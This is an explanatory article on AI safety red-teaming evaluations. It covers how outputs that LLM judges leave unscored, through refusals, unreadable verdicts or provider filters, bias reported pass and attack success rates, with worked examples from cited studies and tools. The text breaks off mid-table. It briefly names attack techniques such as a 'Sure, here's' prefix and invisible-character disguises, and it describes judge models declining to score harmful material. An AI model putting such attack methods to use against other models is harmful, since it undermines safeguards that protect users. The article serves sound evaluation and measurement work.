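# Unscored outputs in AI safety evaluations: testing whether missing scores are spread evenly before trusting pass rates

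## How a safety pass rate is computed and where scores go missing

Before an AI developer releases a language model, it usually tests how the model handles requests it should not fulfil, such as instructions for making a weapon or a fake news story ready to post. In red teaming, a form of this test, testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful material out of the model. They collect a set of prompts, give them to the model, have each reply scored as safe or unsafe, and publish the share scored safe, which is called the pass rate. The model being tested is the target model, and the person, classifier program or other language model that scores the replies is the judge.

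Pass rates go by several names, and each applies only to the set of prompts tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the reply did not help with the harm requested. The rate was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, with both models tested without the extra instructions that Anthropic's consumer website adds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" and, for adversarial prompts, the share of attacks that the model refused. Neither company's figures describe everyday use. OpenAI built its main prompt set around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

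### One prompt from start to finish

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested two of Meta's open models using AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, such as writing a fake news story.

The prompt first needs a harm category, here misinformation. AdvBench has no categories of its own, so Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sorted prompts from it into seven categories by keyword for a test in English and Somali, then spot-checked the results. Anthropic uses 16 policy areas. The testers may then add an attack to the prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's".

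The target model then replies. In one case that Wan and colleagues describe, it wrote a plainly absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear.

The judge reads the reply, usually together with the request, and gives a verdict. Judges disagreed about the pirate story, so whether it counted as a pass would depend on which judge was used. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI's moderation tool both flagged it for violence. The classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, passed it as parody, as did the language model GPT-4o when given written criteria.

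The last step is to count the verdicts. Most red-teaming papers, including 66 of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, report an attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that the judge considers successful. If every output is judged either safe or unsafe, the pass rate is 100% minus the attack success rate, so a 5% attack success rate means a 95% pass rate. But an output with no verdict is counted as neither safe nor unsafe.

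The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The new attack's rate came from generating 392 replies to each prompt and judging only the most promising one, while the older attack's rate came from a single reply per prompt. Dahir's test avoids this problem because it also uses one reply per prompt, so each prompt has exactly one output.

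A refusal by the target model normally counts as a pass. On roughly that reasoning, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a "reject rate", the share of queries that a model declines to answer. This rate does not count refusals by the judge, which leave the target model's reply without a score.

### Why the judge is usually a language model, and why it may decline

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, write that most work relies on automated judges because human judges cost too much. Their own comparison of two automated judges covered 5,269,564 replies, too many for a team of people to read. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, also describe human judging as ideal but infeasible at scale. Among the 76 papers reviewed by Wan and colleagues, 39 used a safety classifier, 35 a language model with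 a judging prompt, 14 a simple search for refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, and many used more than one of these methods. Many of the classifiers are also language models. HarmBench's, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training for the task.

These judges make mistakes. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote replies in a storytelling style, the human verdicts stayed the same, but HarmBench's classifier went from missing 12% of the unsafe replies to missing 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge undercounts successful attacks on the first and overcounts them on the second. Wrong scores can be found by checking a sample against human labels, but a missing score leaves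 nothing to check.

When the judge is a general-purpose model, missing scores on harmful material are almost a built-in problem. To score a reply about nerve agents, the judge has to read both the request and the target model's reply. Developers train general-purpose models to decline such material, and a provider may also run a safety filter over everything that passes through its service. Neither the training nor the filter reliably distinguishes a tester who wants the text graded from a user who wants the text itself. A classifier that can only output a label is presumably less prone to this problem.

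Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, ran into missing scores while testing a Brazilian Portuguese model. Claude graded the replies on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model gives marks from 1 to 10. The safety category had six prompts, and Claude declined to mark replies to two of them, for every model in the comparison and whatever the reply contained. The team's software received each refusal as a successful response rather than an error, so it didn't crash and averaged the remaining four marks. When the team searched the project's earlier results, they found the same gap in all eight files of MT-Bench scores.

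In Dahir's milder case, a Claude judge declined to score 34 of 800 outputs, and Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, labelled those by hand. Scores can also go missing when a judge returns text that the scoring software cannot read.

### 95% of what?

Suppose a developer gives a target model 1,000 prompts and gets 1,000 outputs. The judge scores 900 of them, passing 855 and failing 45. The developer divides 855 by 900 and reports a pass rate of 95%.

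The arithmetic is right, but 95% is the pass rate for only the 900 outputs that the judge scored. Most readers want to know the rate for all 1,000. Using 95% as that rate assumes that the 100 unscored outputs would have passed about as often as the rest.

The unscored replies might have passed. They might also be the worst in the set, if the judge declined to score them because they contained so much dangerous detail. Or the judge may have reacted to the request alone, as Claude apparently did on the two Portuguese prompts, in which case some of the unscored replies could be polite refusals that would have passed easily. The true pass rate could therefore be well below 95% or slightly above it.

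Some researchers disclose that they exclude unscored outputs. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies how models refuse, gives rates for 14 harm categories over successfully judged replies only, and reports the number of judged replies for each model. For GPT-4 Turbo that number is 199 out of 200, so the missing one can make little difference. In the invented case, 45 outputs are known failures and 100 have no verdict, so the unknowns outnumber the failures by more than two to one. Safety results are prone to this problem because good models rarely fail, and a gap that would be trivial next to a 50% failure rate can greatly distort a 5% one.

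### Where the gaps fall

A stratum is a group of outputs that the testers define before scoring starts. The outputs in it share a harm category, a target model, or both, for example one model's replies to the misinformation prompts. A stratum's unscored rate is the share of its outputs that have no usable score.

In the 1,000-output case, the overall unscored rate is 10%. Suppose the prompts cover ten harm categories with 100 outputs each. The judge might have left 10 outputs unscored in every category, or 91 in the chemical weapons category and one in each of the others. The developer could report a 95% pass rate either way, but in the second case a reader could learn almost nothing about chemical weapons from that figure.

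Missing scores can also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by less than two percentage points on Anthropic's harmless response rate, and most of that difference comes from a single policy area, illegal substances. If a judge left most of Fable 5.1's replies in that area unscored, much of the gap could disappear from the reported results even if neither model behaved differently.

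Homogeneity is the hypothesis that every stratum has the same underlying unscored rate. Even if it does, the observed rates can differ by chance, just as two fair coins tossed 100 times each will rarely give the same number of heads. Dahir's judge declined 12 of the 400 English outputs (3%) and 22 of the 400 Somali ones (5.5%). The judge may be more likely to decline Somali text, or it may be equally likely to decline either language and the difference arose by chance. A statistical test measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if the underlying rates were equal.

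Whether missing scores look evenly spread can depend on how the results are grouped. In the Portuguese safety category of Menezes and colleagues, the same two of six prompts are unscored for all six models. Grouped by model, the unscored rate is identical, and the models are at least compared on the same four prompts. Grouped by prompt, the rate is 100% for two prompts and zero for the other four.

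### What survey statisticians call nonresponse

Surveys have always had this problem. Suppose a polling firm contacts 1,000 people and 900 answer. If the 100 who don't answer resemble the others, the poll only loses a little precision. If they differ, the published percentage is off, and contacting more people in the same way doesn't fix it, because the same kinds of people will still be underrepresented. For example, a survey of working hours can miss the people who work the longest hours, because they have the least time to fill in the form.

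A safety evaluation is fairly similar to such a survey. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed across a whole range of harmful requests, beyond the prompts tested. The prompts are a sample from that range, as the 1,000 people are a sample from a country, and an unscored output corresponds to a person who did not answer. Statisticians have also dealt with scores missing because judges withheld them. The test for equal unscored rates comes from a study of Italian peer review, where some reviewers refused to score papers.

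An unscored output is saved on disk, so a person can still read it, whereas a pollster usually cannot get an answer from someone who refuses to give one.

Dahir labelled by hand the outputs that the judge declined to score. Of the 22 declined Somali outputs, 2 were refusals (about 9%), 3 gave harmful help, and 17 were garbled, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify. By subtraction from the totals, the judge itself labelled 378 Somali outputs and found 95 refusals (about 25%). In English, all 12 declined outputs were refusals, compared with 367 of the 388 that the judge labelled (about 95%), so the missing English outputs were if anything safer than the rest. These counts are too small to rely on, but they suggest that missing scores from one judge in one experiment can skew refusal rates in opposite directions, so a rule of thumb may not correct for them.

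Missing scores matter little for most purposes when very few outputs are unscored, since two missing scores in 1,000 can't change the pass rate much. When more are missing, whether a reader can believe the pass rate depends on which outputs went unscored and how they would have scored. The testers have a record of which ones are missing, but they can't tell how those outputs would have scored unless someone goes back and reads them. A test of equal unscored rates uses only the numbers of scored and unscored outputs in each stratum. It can show that the gaps are more uneven than chance would explain, but it doesn't judge any of the missing outputs. This leaves open how much passing or failing the test should affect a reader's confidence in the 95% pass rate.

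## What counts as an unscored output, and how often it happens

An output is unscored if the testers ran the target model on the prompt and planned to score the result, but it still has no usable score after every retry and repair their plan allows. A score is usable if the scoring rules specify how to count it. An output counts as unscored whatever the reason its score is missing, though testers should record the reason.

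UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes scored from unscored outputs in nearly the same way for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The policy gives an example with four outputs. The judge marks one correct and one incorrect, the scoring code crashes on another, and the judge's verdict on the last is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, because one of the two scored outputs is correct. It counts only the output with the unreadable verdict as unscored, because it logs the crash as an error. Under the definition used here, both are unscored, so the unscored rate is 50% rather than 25%.

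Inspect's summary count of unscored outputs can also be too low when testers run each prompt several times. If one run of a prompt is correct and another is unscored, the default averaging gives the prompt full marks and counts it as scored. Testers need the logs of individual outputs to calculate a reliable unscored rate.

### What it is easily confused with

When the target model declines a request, the output has a result, normally a good one, even if there is no text to read. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 542 prompts about biological risks, records a refusal whenever the provider's content filter stops the target model's reply. *SayDo* (2026), which covers models that control robots, does the same, as does the *Refusal Scorer* in Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, reports separate rates for model refusals and provider blocks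 and excludes both from its pass rate. Those runs still have a known result, so they aren't unscored.

An "unclear" label is also a verdict, because the judge has classified the reply. Dahir's judge could label a reply refused, complied or unclear, using the last for empty, off-topic or gibberish replies. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), replies with the similar label "ambiguous" count in the denominator of the harmful-compliance rate but not the numerator, so each one lowers the rate slightly. An unscored output can later receive a verdict. The 17 Somali outputs that Dahir found impossible to classify were unscored when the judge declined them, but had a verdict once Dahir labelled them by hand.

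An output that is scored incorrectly still counts as scored. For example, if a safety classifier passes a dangerous reply because it reads like a story, the pass rate includes that reply, wrongly counted as a pass.

Items that testers leave out by design don't count as unscored outputs, as long as the decision comes before the results. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, describes a risk from corrupted summaries but keeps it out of the main scoring, on the grounds that it is too broad for a first benchmark. If a team drops a harm category after seeing the judge refuse to score most of it, those outputs still count as unscored.

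### Hard cases

Many borderline cases depend on which model failed. UK AISI's rule is to mark an answer incorrect when the target model ignores the required format, and to leave the result unscored when the software cannot read the judge's verdict.

**An empty reply** from the target model is unscored only if no scoring rule covers it. Usually one does, though testers disagree about the score. Inspect can label an empty reply "no answer", which counts as zero, and Dahir's scheme calls it unclear. The keyword screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) counts it as a non-refusal. Empty replies aren't always deliberate. In that study, a reasoning model left its final answer empty because it ran out of room before it finished thinking.

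Sometimes the target model produces no output. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) excluded 167 of 12,150 responses to adversarial prompts because of execution errors. CroissantLLM accounted for 100 of these, 96 of them because the prompt was too long for the model. Missing outputs belong on their own line in the results because they shrink the denominator, just as unscored outputs do.

**A truncated reply**, where the target model hits its length limit, is scored if the judge can classify it. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) has an "unfinished" label for such replies. On 150 HarmBench prompts, its unmodified model gave 138 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 7 unfinished replies, so all 150 have a verdict. The study counts responses with no usable label in a separate column.

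**A provider filter that blocks the judge** leaves the output unscored, whereas the same filter acting on the target model would have produced a refusal. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, calls such a block a judge-side failure and says the case is marked inconclusive, not scored zero. The filter in that case returns an error code, but a refusal by Claude doesn't, and Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Providers also use different words for a refusal, and *JudgeSense*, a test of how judges react to rephrased instructions, notes that software that recognizes only one provider's wording would report no refusals for the others.

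**A judge that answers "N/A"** may or may not have scored the output. If the scoring rules define N/A as a result and say how to count it, it works like "unclear". If N/A means that the judge couldn't decide, the output is unscored. Software can obscure this difference. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect by default converts any text value it doesn't recognise, such as "pass", to zero. It would presumably do the same with an "N/A" from a custom scorer.

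An output is most clearly unscored when the software can't read the judge's verdict. Inspect's built-in judges don't retry when this happens. Some teams record a number when a verdict is missing. The original runs of *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade code, counted a network failure during grading as a zero. Such an output is still unscored, because the software assigned the zero without a verdict from the judge.

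**A split panel** of judges can leave an output unscored. Three judges choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" always produce a majority if all three answer. UK AISI's *Model Grading* requires more than half of the whole panel to agree, so if one verdict is unreadable and the other two disagree, the output goes unscored. If the other two agree, the output gets their score. BioTIER used three judges, who reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they graded, so losing one judge would seldom have left a tie.

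When a human reviewer opts out of disturbing material, the output goes unscored unless someone else takes the item. The reviewers in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) could skip individual items or withdraw at any time without penalty, and the researchers capped how much they saw each day. These protections are good practice, but they affect the data differently. Skipped items are probably the most disturbing ones, which in a safety test may well include the worst failures. A reviewer who quits leaves the rest of the batch unread, including mild items. A daily cap may only delay the scores. Testers can tell these gaps apart only if they record the reason for each, since a blank cell could equally mean that the reviewer found the text unreadable or never got to it. Published counts of skipped items seem rare, so the size of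 the problem is hard to judge.

### The Manacá refusals

Menezes and colleagues published their report in October 2026. Their model, Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, comes from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing and has about 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared it with an earlier version that had no safety training and with four other Portuguese-language models. Claude left two safety prompts unmarked for these six models on the Portuguese MT-Bench, where safety is one of nine categories.

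The six models respond very differently to harmful requests. On a separate set of 218 harmful prompts, the finished Manacá model refused 97.2%, while TeenyTinyLlama-460m, the smallest of the others, refused 3.2%. Claude therefore probably saw both polite refusals and attempts to help, and it declined to mark any of them. This suggests that the request alone led Claude to refuse. But the evidence covers only two prompts and one judge. The team had no budget for a second judge from another developer, so it is unclear whether a different model would have marked the same replies.

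On the four safety prompts that Claude marked, the finished Manacá model averaged 9.00 and Tucano2-qwen, its strongest rival, averaged 9.75. That is a total difference of three points over four replies, and each model was missing two marks that could have been anything from 1 to 10. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that four items are too few to distinguish the two models.

The project's eight earlier files of MT-Bench scores showed none of this. They gave a safety average without mentioning the missing marks. The averages were correct for the marks that existed, so the team kept them but changed how it reports the results. It now gives the number of marks each average is based on and a count of judge refusals for each model.

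They also recommend recording judge refusals for each item, because a count per model doesn't show that the same two prompts went unscored every time.

Dahir had already reported the same refusal signal from a Claude judge in May 2026, although Menezes and colleagues found no earlier description of this failure in the work they reviewed.

### Measured rates

Larger studies of missing scores mostly come from outside safety testing. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged the feedback from every model as valid or invalid. About 18,000 of roughly 193,000 outputs, or 9.7%, had no label.

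Most of these gaps came from formatting. The judges had to copy out each piece of feedback and its line number along with their label, and if the copy didn't match the original, the software couldn't tell which feedback the label belonged to. Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4.1 left fewer gaps than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The researchers then loosened the matching by accepting "incorrect" for "invalid", allowing small differences in wording, and matching a range of lines by its first line. This cut the missing share to 3.5%, so nearly two-thirds of the missing labels had been in the judges' text.

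The repair reduced the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback from 14.8% to 4.8%. The researchers combined the 14 judges by majority vote, and feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so a missing vote counted as a vote against. A team that reports an unscored rate should therefore say whether it was measured before or after such repairs. The 9.7% figure is weak evidence about red teaming, since a judge has no reason to refuse to read feedback on a student's code.

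DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, examined where scores were missing when five LLM judges evaluated an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Each judge had to give 8,400 scores, rating 1,200 replies on seven metrics. One metric was safety, meaning whether the advice could harm a patient, but this was not a red-team test, and no dental expert had checked the replies.

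Google's Gemma-4-31B-it was missing 137 scores (1.6%), 107 of them on correctness and completeness, the two metrics where the judge also had to compare the reply with a reference answer. Its missing scores tended to come with longer prompts. Qwen3.8-27B was missing 54 scores, 25 of them on following instructions, and Granite-4.2-30B was missing seven. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were missing none, but DeShong and colleagues ran them through their chat interfaces and caution that the results may not be comparable.

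Gemma's missing scores made up 1.6% of the total but were spread over 125 replies, so 10.4% of the replies lacked at least one score. An analysis that needs all seven scores for every reply would have to exclude those replies.

When the team reran the missing items on its three self-hosted judges, the same scores went missing again. Those judges ran at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely next word at each step, so a rerun mostly repeats the first attempt. Retrying works better for a temporary network fault than for a judge that fails on a particular input. Truncated replies weren't the main cause of the missing scores, since four of the five judges scored all 35 of them on every metric.

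The highest rates come from a study that let judges abstain. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), which is not a safety evaluation either, tested models that mark answers to questions about images. The researchers damaged the material, such as by blanking out the image or deleting the question, to see whether the judges would lower their marks. In the main experiment, judges had to give a mark from 1 to 10. In a follow-up, three of them could answer N/A.

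On items with the image, the question or both removed, GPT-5 mini answered N/A 49% of the time, Qwen3-VL 54% and LLaVA-Critic only 10%. With both removed, GPT-5 mini abstained on 87% of items and Qwen3-VL on 96%. All three almost never abstained on items with harmless changes, such as an added caption. Much of this abstention was reasonable, since nobody can mark an answer without knowing the question. A judge's unscored rate can therefore range from almost zero to nearly 100% depending on the item, and it also depends on whether the instructions allow N/A.

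Lee and colleagues excluded the N/A items and concluded that the overall scores changed only marginally. Qwen3-VL's overall reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.660 to 0.607. But on the items with missing material, which had most of the N/A results, it fell from 0.377 to 0.176.

The rates are usually lower in safety evaluations that publish them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had no unknown verdicts in 72,620 judged outputs. In one experiment in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, three of the settings tested each lost two or three of 73 labels. Outside safety, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that each of seven judges failed to give a valid mark less than 3% of the time, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity questions, found that at least 99.99%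 of verdicts were in the right format.

*The Safety Operator* (2026) tests ways of adjusting a model's safety instructions. After its judge made five passes over each reply, 2.70% of replies still had no valid verdict. The rate was 0.38–0.95% for one group of settings and 2.77–3.33% for another, so the failures depended on something that differed between the groups, most likely the replies. The paper argues that the missing verdicts don't favour either side of its comparisons, because they came from formatting failures unrelated to the request. But if the failures depended on the replies, the missing verdicts could still favour one group, even if the requests played no part.

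Figures on judge refusals by harm category are hard to find. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, reports that many models' safety-first design can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training text. That fits Dahir's higher count in Somali, but it concerns language rather than harm category. The Manacá refusals all fell within one broad safety category. It is therefore unclear whether judges refuse to score replies about chemical weapons more often than replies about fraud, although any team that has kept its judge's logs could check.

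## How the treatment of unscored outputs changes the reported number

In the 1,000-output case, the judge passed 855 outputs, failed 45 and left 100 unscored. The developer still has to publish something. It can drop the 100, count them all as passes, count them all as failures, list them as a separate category, or let a cruder rule score them, such as a search for refusal phrases. The first three treatments give these results:

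| Treatment of the 100 | Passes it assumes among them | Pass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Count them as passes | 100 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Count them as failures | 0 | 85.5% | 14.5% |

Dropping the unscored outputs and reporting 95% for the whole set assumes that 95 of the missing 100 would have passed. This assumption is easy to miss because nobody enters a score for those outputs. It is also close to the most generous assumption possible. When a model passes nearly everything the judge scores, dropping the unscored outputs gives almost the same rate as counting them all as passes, here half a point lower. The other two rows show the highest and lowest pass rates that the missing scores allow.

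### When each treatment makes sense

**Dropping** unscored outputs works best when the scores are missing for a reason unrelated to the replies, such as a network fault that hit outputs at random. It also avoids counting the judge's failures against the target model. If the same prompts go unscored for every model, as in the Manacá comparison, dropping them at least means that all the models are compared on the same prompts. Dropping is much harder to justify when a judge refuses to score the most dangerous replies.

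**Counting unscored outputs as passes** is hard to defend when a developer claims that its own model is safe. It suits a researcher who claims that a new attack works, because the total then includes only successes that the judge scored as such. It may also be accurate if the judge declined to score an output because of the request, and the target model had refused that request. This was the case for the English outputs that Dahir's judge declined to score, but for few of the Somali ones.

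Counting missing scores as failures is the cautious choice when certifying a model, because if the model still clears the required pass rate, missing scores can't be the reason. It also gives the developer a motive to fix the judge's scoring failures. But the same choice would raise an attack's reported success rate from 4.5%, counting only confirmed cases, to 14.5%.

Counting unscored outputs as failures can also overstate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose an old model and its replacement both pass 95% of the outputs that the judge scores, but the judge skips a tenth of the old model's outputs and none of the new one's. The old model then gets 85.5% and the new one 95%. The developer could announce a 9.5-point improvement that came entirely from the judge skipping fewer outputs.

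Some programmers record a missing score as zero, which can count as a pass or a failure depending on the tool. In DataRobot's safety test, a safe reply gets 1 and an unsafe one gets 0, so a missing score recorded as zero would count as a failure. In the judge module of garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, 1 means the attack worked and 0 means it didn't, so the same zero would count as a pass. A programmer who copied the line of code from one tool to the other would therefore switch whether missing scores count as passes or failures.

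### Reporting gaps separately

Reporting unscored outputs as a separate category, as in 85.5% passed, 4.5% failed and 10% unscored, avoids assuming how they would have been scored. Readers usually also want a single pass rate, which requires deciding whether to include unscored outputs in the denominator.

Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the guide to a red-teaming tool for AI agents, gives an example in which three of six attacks succeeded, two failed and one ended in an error. The tool drops the errored attack and prints a success rate of 60%, three out of five, with a note beside it that one errored attack was excluded. Readers can therefore work out that the rate over all six attacks would be 50% if the errored attack counted as a failure and 67% if it counted as a success.

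The saved results are easier to misread. The "passed" field is always set to true for errored attacks, so counting that field gives three passes out of six (50%) instead of two out of five (40%). The guide tells users to check a different field.

Some errors in Strands Agents occur because the attacker, which is also a language model, refuses to continue partway through an attack. If the messages it had already sent broke the target's defences, the tool counts the attack as successful. Otherwise, it leaves the attack out of the calculation. That is reasonable, since the target never faced the full attack, but it raises the attack success rate because only unsuccessful attacks are removed.

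### Cruder rules and the 22-point gap

A fallback rule is attractive because it always produces a score. The simplest one in safety testing passes any reply that contains a phrase such as "I can't help" and fails the rest. An English phrase list would probably have failed nearly all of the 22 Somali outputs that Dahir's judge declined to score, although only 3 of them gave harmful help. The fallback would also have reduced the unscored rate to zero, so readers would not know that two methods had produced the scores.

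Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much a benchmark's score can depend on its fallback, the rule for answers that the scoring code can't read. They audited the official scoring code of eight published benchmarks, most of them based on multiple-choice questions about images. They saved the answers of five small open models and changed only the fallback. These were multimodal benchmarks rather than safety tests, and the unreadable text came from the target model, not from a judge, but anyone writing scoring code for a safety test also has to decide how to treat unreadable outputs.

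The biggest effect in their main results was on MMAD, a test about defects in industrial parts. Its official rule picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however poor the match. Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The rule turned this into "Yes", which happened to be the right answer.

Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under that rule. When Hasan and Lwowski marked the unreadable answers wrong instead, its score on the same replies fell 21 points to 44.4%. Llama-3.2-11B had the largest drop, 22 points, from 74.1% to 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear option letter, so their scores didn't change.

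The published figures are enough to estimate how the models would score if unreadable answers were dropped, which neither rule does. Pixtral gave 489 unreadable answers to 1,670 questions and would score about 63% without them. Llama's unreadable share was 37%, and it would score about 83%, higher than under either rule. Llama's lead over Pixtral would grow to about 20 points, from 8 or 9 under the two rules in the audit.

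Human readers checked 110 of the unreadable replies to find out what the models had answered. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% of the replies gave the correct answer in words.

Reading the answers more accurately helped more than improving the fallback. In MathVista, another of the eight, a language model first extracts the answer from the reply, which cut the effect of the fallback from 10 points to 0.9. On ScienceQA, the code accepted an answer like "The answer is B." but not the same sentence with the letter in brackets. Accepting both raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

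A fallback can't move a score by more than the share of outputs it applies to. On MMAD, it applied to 29% of Pixtral's answers and 37% of Llama's. Most safety evaluations that publish an unscored rate report a few percent or less, so changing the fallback in one of them could move the pass rate by a few points at most. That is still larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on Anthropic's harmless response rate, which is less than two points.

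Even when every output is scored, the pass rate can depend on how the scoring script extracts answers. The reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave no unreadable answers on MMAD, but it tended to restate the options before choosing one. Eleven of the benchmark's 13 scoring scripts keep the last option letter in the text, and two keep the first. The model scores 78.4% when the last letter is used and 68.9% when the first is used.

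### Echoed replies, counted three ways

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, applied three treatments to replies in a safety test. They disguised 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and sent them to the open model Tülu 3, which often just repeated the request. When the disguise was invisible characters inserted between the letters, the final version of Tülu 3 repeated 67 of the harmful requests and 74 of the harmless ones.

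The study reports how much more often the model refused harmful requests than harmless ones. The difference was 69 percentage points with the echoes dropped, 17 with them counted as refusals and 24 with them counted as non-refusals. Dropping them gives the largest difference because most outputs in both groups were echoes, and counting them all the same way brings the two refusal rates closer together.

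The refusal rates themselves changed even more. The published figures imply that the model refused 28 or 29 of the 33 harmful requests that it didn't echo. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was therefore 85 or 88% if the echoes are dropped, 95 or 96% if they count as refusals, and 28 or 29% if they count as non-refusals.

When Zhang and colleagues instead disguised the requests with lookalike letters, the same model echoed only 2 harmful and 6 harmless requests. The two groups then differed by 42 to 46 points under every treatment.

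### What evaluation tools do by default

According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect has left an output unscored by default when it can't read the judge's verdict since version 0.3.245, released on 8 July 2026. Earlier versions marked the output incorrect. UK AISI changed this so that unreadable verdicts would stay visible instead of inflating the count of incorrect answers.

Suppose that all 100 gaps in the 1,000-output case came from unreadable verdicts. If "correct" means safe, the pass rate would have been 85.5% in June and 95% in August, with the same outputs and the same judge. Some testers instead define "correct" as a successful attack. For them, the old default counted every gap as a pass, so the rate would have fallen from 95.5% to 95%.

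Inspect later changed in two more ways. Since 16 August, it has left an output unscored if the judge's final grade is a letter that the instructions never offered. Previously, it looked back through the judge's reasoning and used a valid grade mentioned there. UK AISI warns that this change may shift both the scores and the sample counts when testers rescore old logs. Since 2 September, a panel of judges has needed a majority. Before that, the most common grade won, and the order in which the testers had listed the judges broke any tie.

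If a failed call to the judge reaches Inspect as an error, Inspect stops the whole run by default, so testers notice the failure. They can tell Inspect to retry, but according to UK AISI a retry can rerun the target model as well as the judge. The judge may then score a different reply from the one whose scoring failed. Testers who retry until they get a score could therefore favour replies that are easier to score.

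garak also drops outputs it can't score. In garak's *Reporting*, the score is the number of passes divided by the number of outputs evaluated, with a separate count, called "nones", for the rest. If garak can't score any of the outputs for one type of harmful request, the report shows 0 out of 0 and no score, which is much better than a misleading 0% or 100%.

However, the count of nones may not match the number of unscored outputs. Some of garak's judges return no value for the early turns of a long attack because testers only want to score the final turn, so those turns aren't missing a score. The judges' documentation also doesn't specify whether a refusal or an unreadable verdict produces a none, so users would have to check the code or the logs.

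Missing scores also affect garak's hit@k figure, which estimates how often at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds. garak leaves out any prompt with fewer than k scoreable replies, even if one of those replies was a confirmed success for the attacker.

Not every tool drops unscored outputs. According to the documentation page *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*, Thinking Machines' code library scores an output as a failure, with a reward of 0, and saves the error when the judge's response is unreadable or the grading software crashes. In the 1,000-output case, running the same evaluation with this library and with the current version of Inspect could produce pass rates almost ten points apart.

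### What to publish

Readers can undo any of the first three treatments if they know how many outputs passed, failed or went unscored. From 855, 45 and 100, they can calculate every figure in the table above, which they couldn't do from the 95% alone.

Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmark makers publish how often the fallback applies, along with the accuracy under at least two scoring rules. When the result matters, they also suggest that people read a sample of the unreadable answers, which took them about one person-day per benchmark. Menezes and colleagues' item-by-item record of judge refusals would help here by showing which outputs need to be read.

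Two arbitrary rules may both be wrong in the same direction, so the true score may not lie between the two results. On the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, the official scoring code sometimes overrode answers it had already extracted correctly, and Hasan and Lwowski found that the code lowered Llama's score by 19 points. For a safety evaluation, it is more useful to report the pass rate both with unscored outputs dropped and with them counted as failures, which gives 95% and 85.5% in the example. Testers should also name the version of the software they used, since an update to Inspect can change an unchanged model's pass rate.

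## How missing scores bias a pass rate

The scored-only rate, the pass rate after testers drop unscored outputs, can be biased in two ways. The judge may leave a larger share of outputs unscored in some harm categories than in others, which changes the mix of categories behind the rate. Within a category, the unscored outputs might also have passed more or less often than the scored ones. Real evaluations can have both problems at once, but two invented examples show them separately.

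### Fifty missing scores, arranged two ways

A target model answers 200 prompts, 100 about weapons and 100 about fraud. It replies safely to 60 of the weapons prompts and 95 of the fraud prompts, so its true pass rate is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%.

In example A, the judge scores every fraud output but only a random half of the weapons outputs. Of the 50 scored weapons outputs, 30 pass, the same 60% as in the full set.

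In example B, the judge leaves 25 outputs unscored in each category, starting with the failures. All 25 unscored weapons outputs are failures. Fraud has only five failures, so its unscored outputs are those five and 20 passes.

| | Weapons outputs | Fraud outputs | Scored-only rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
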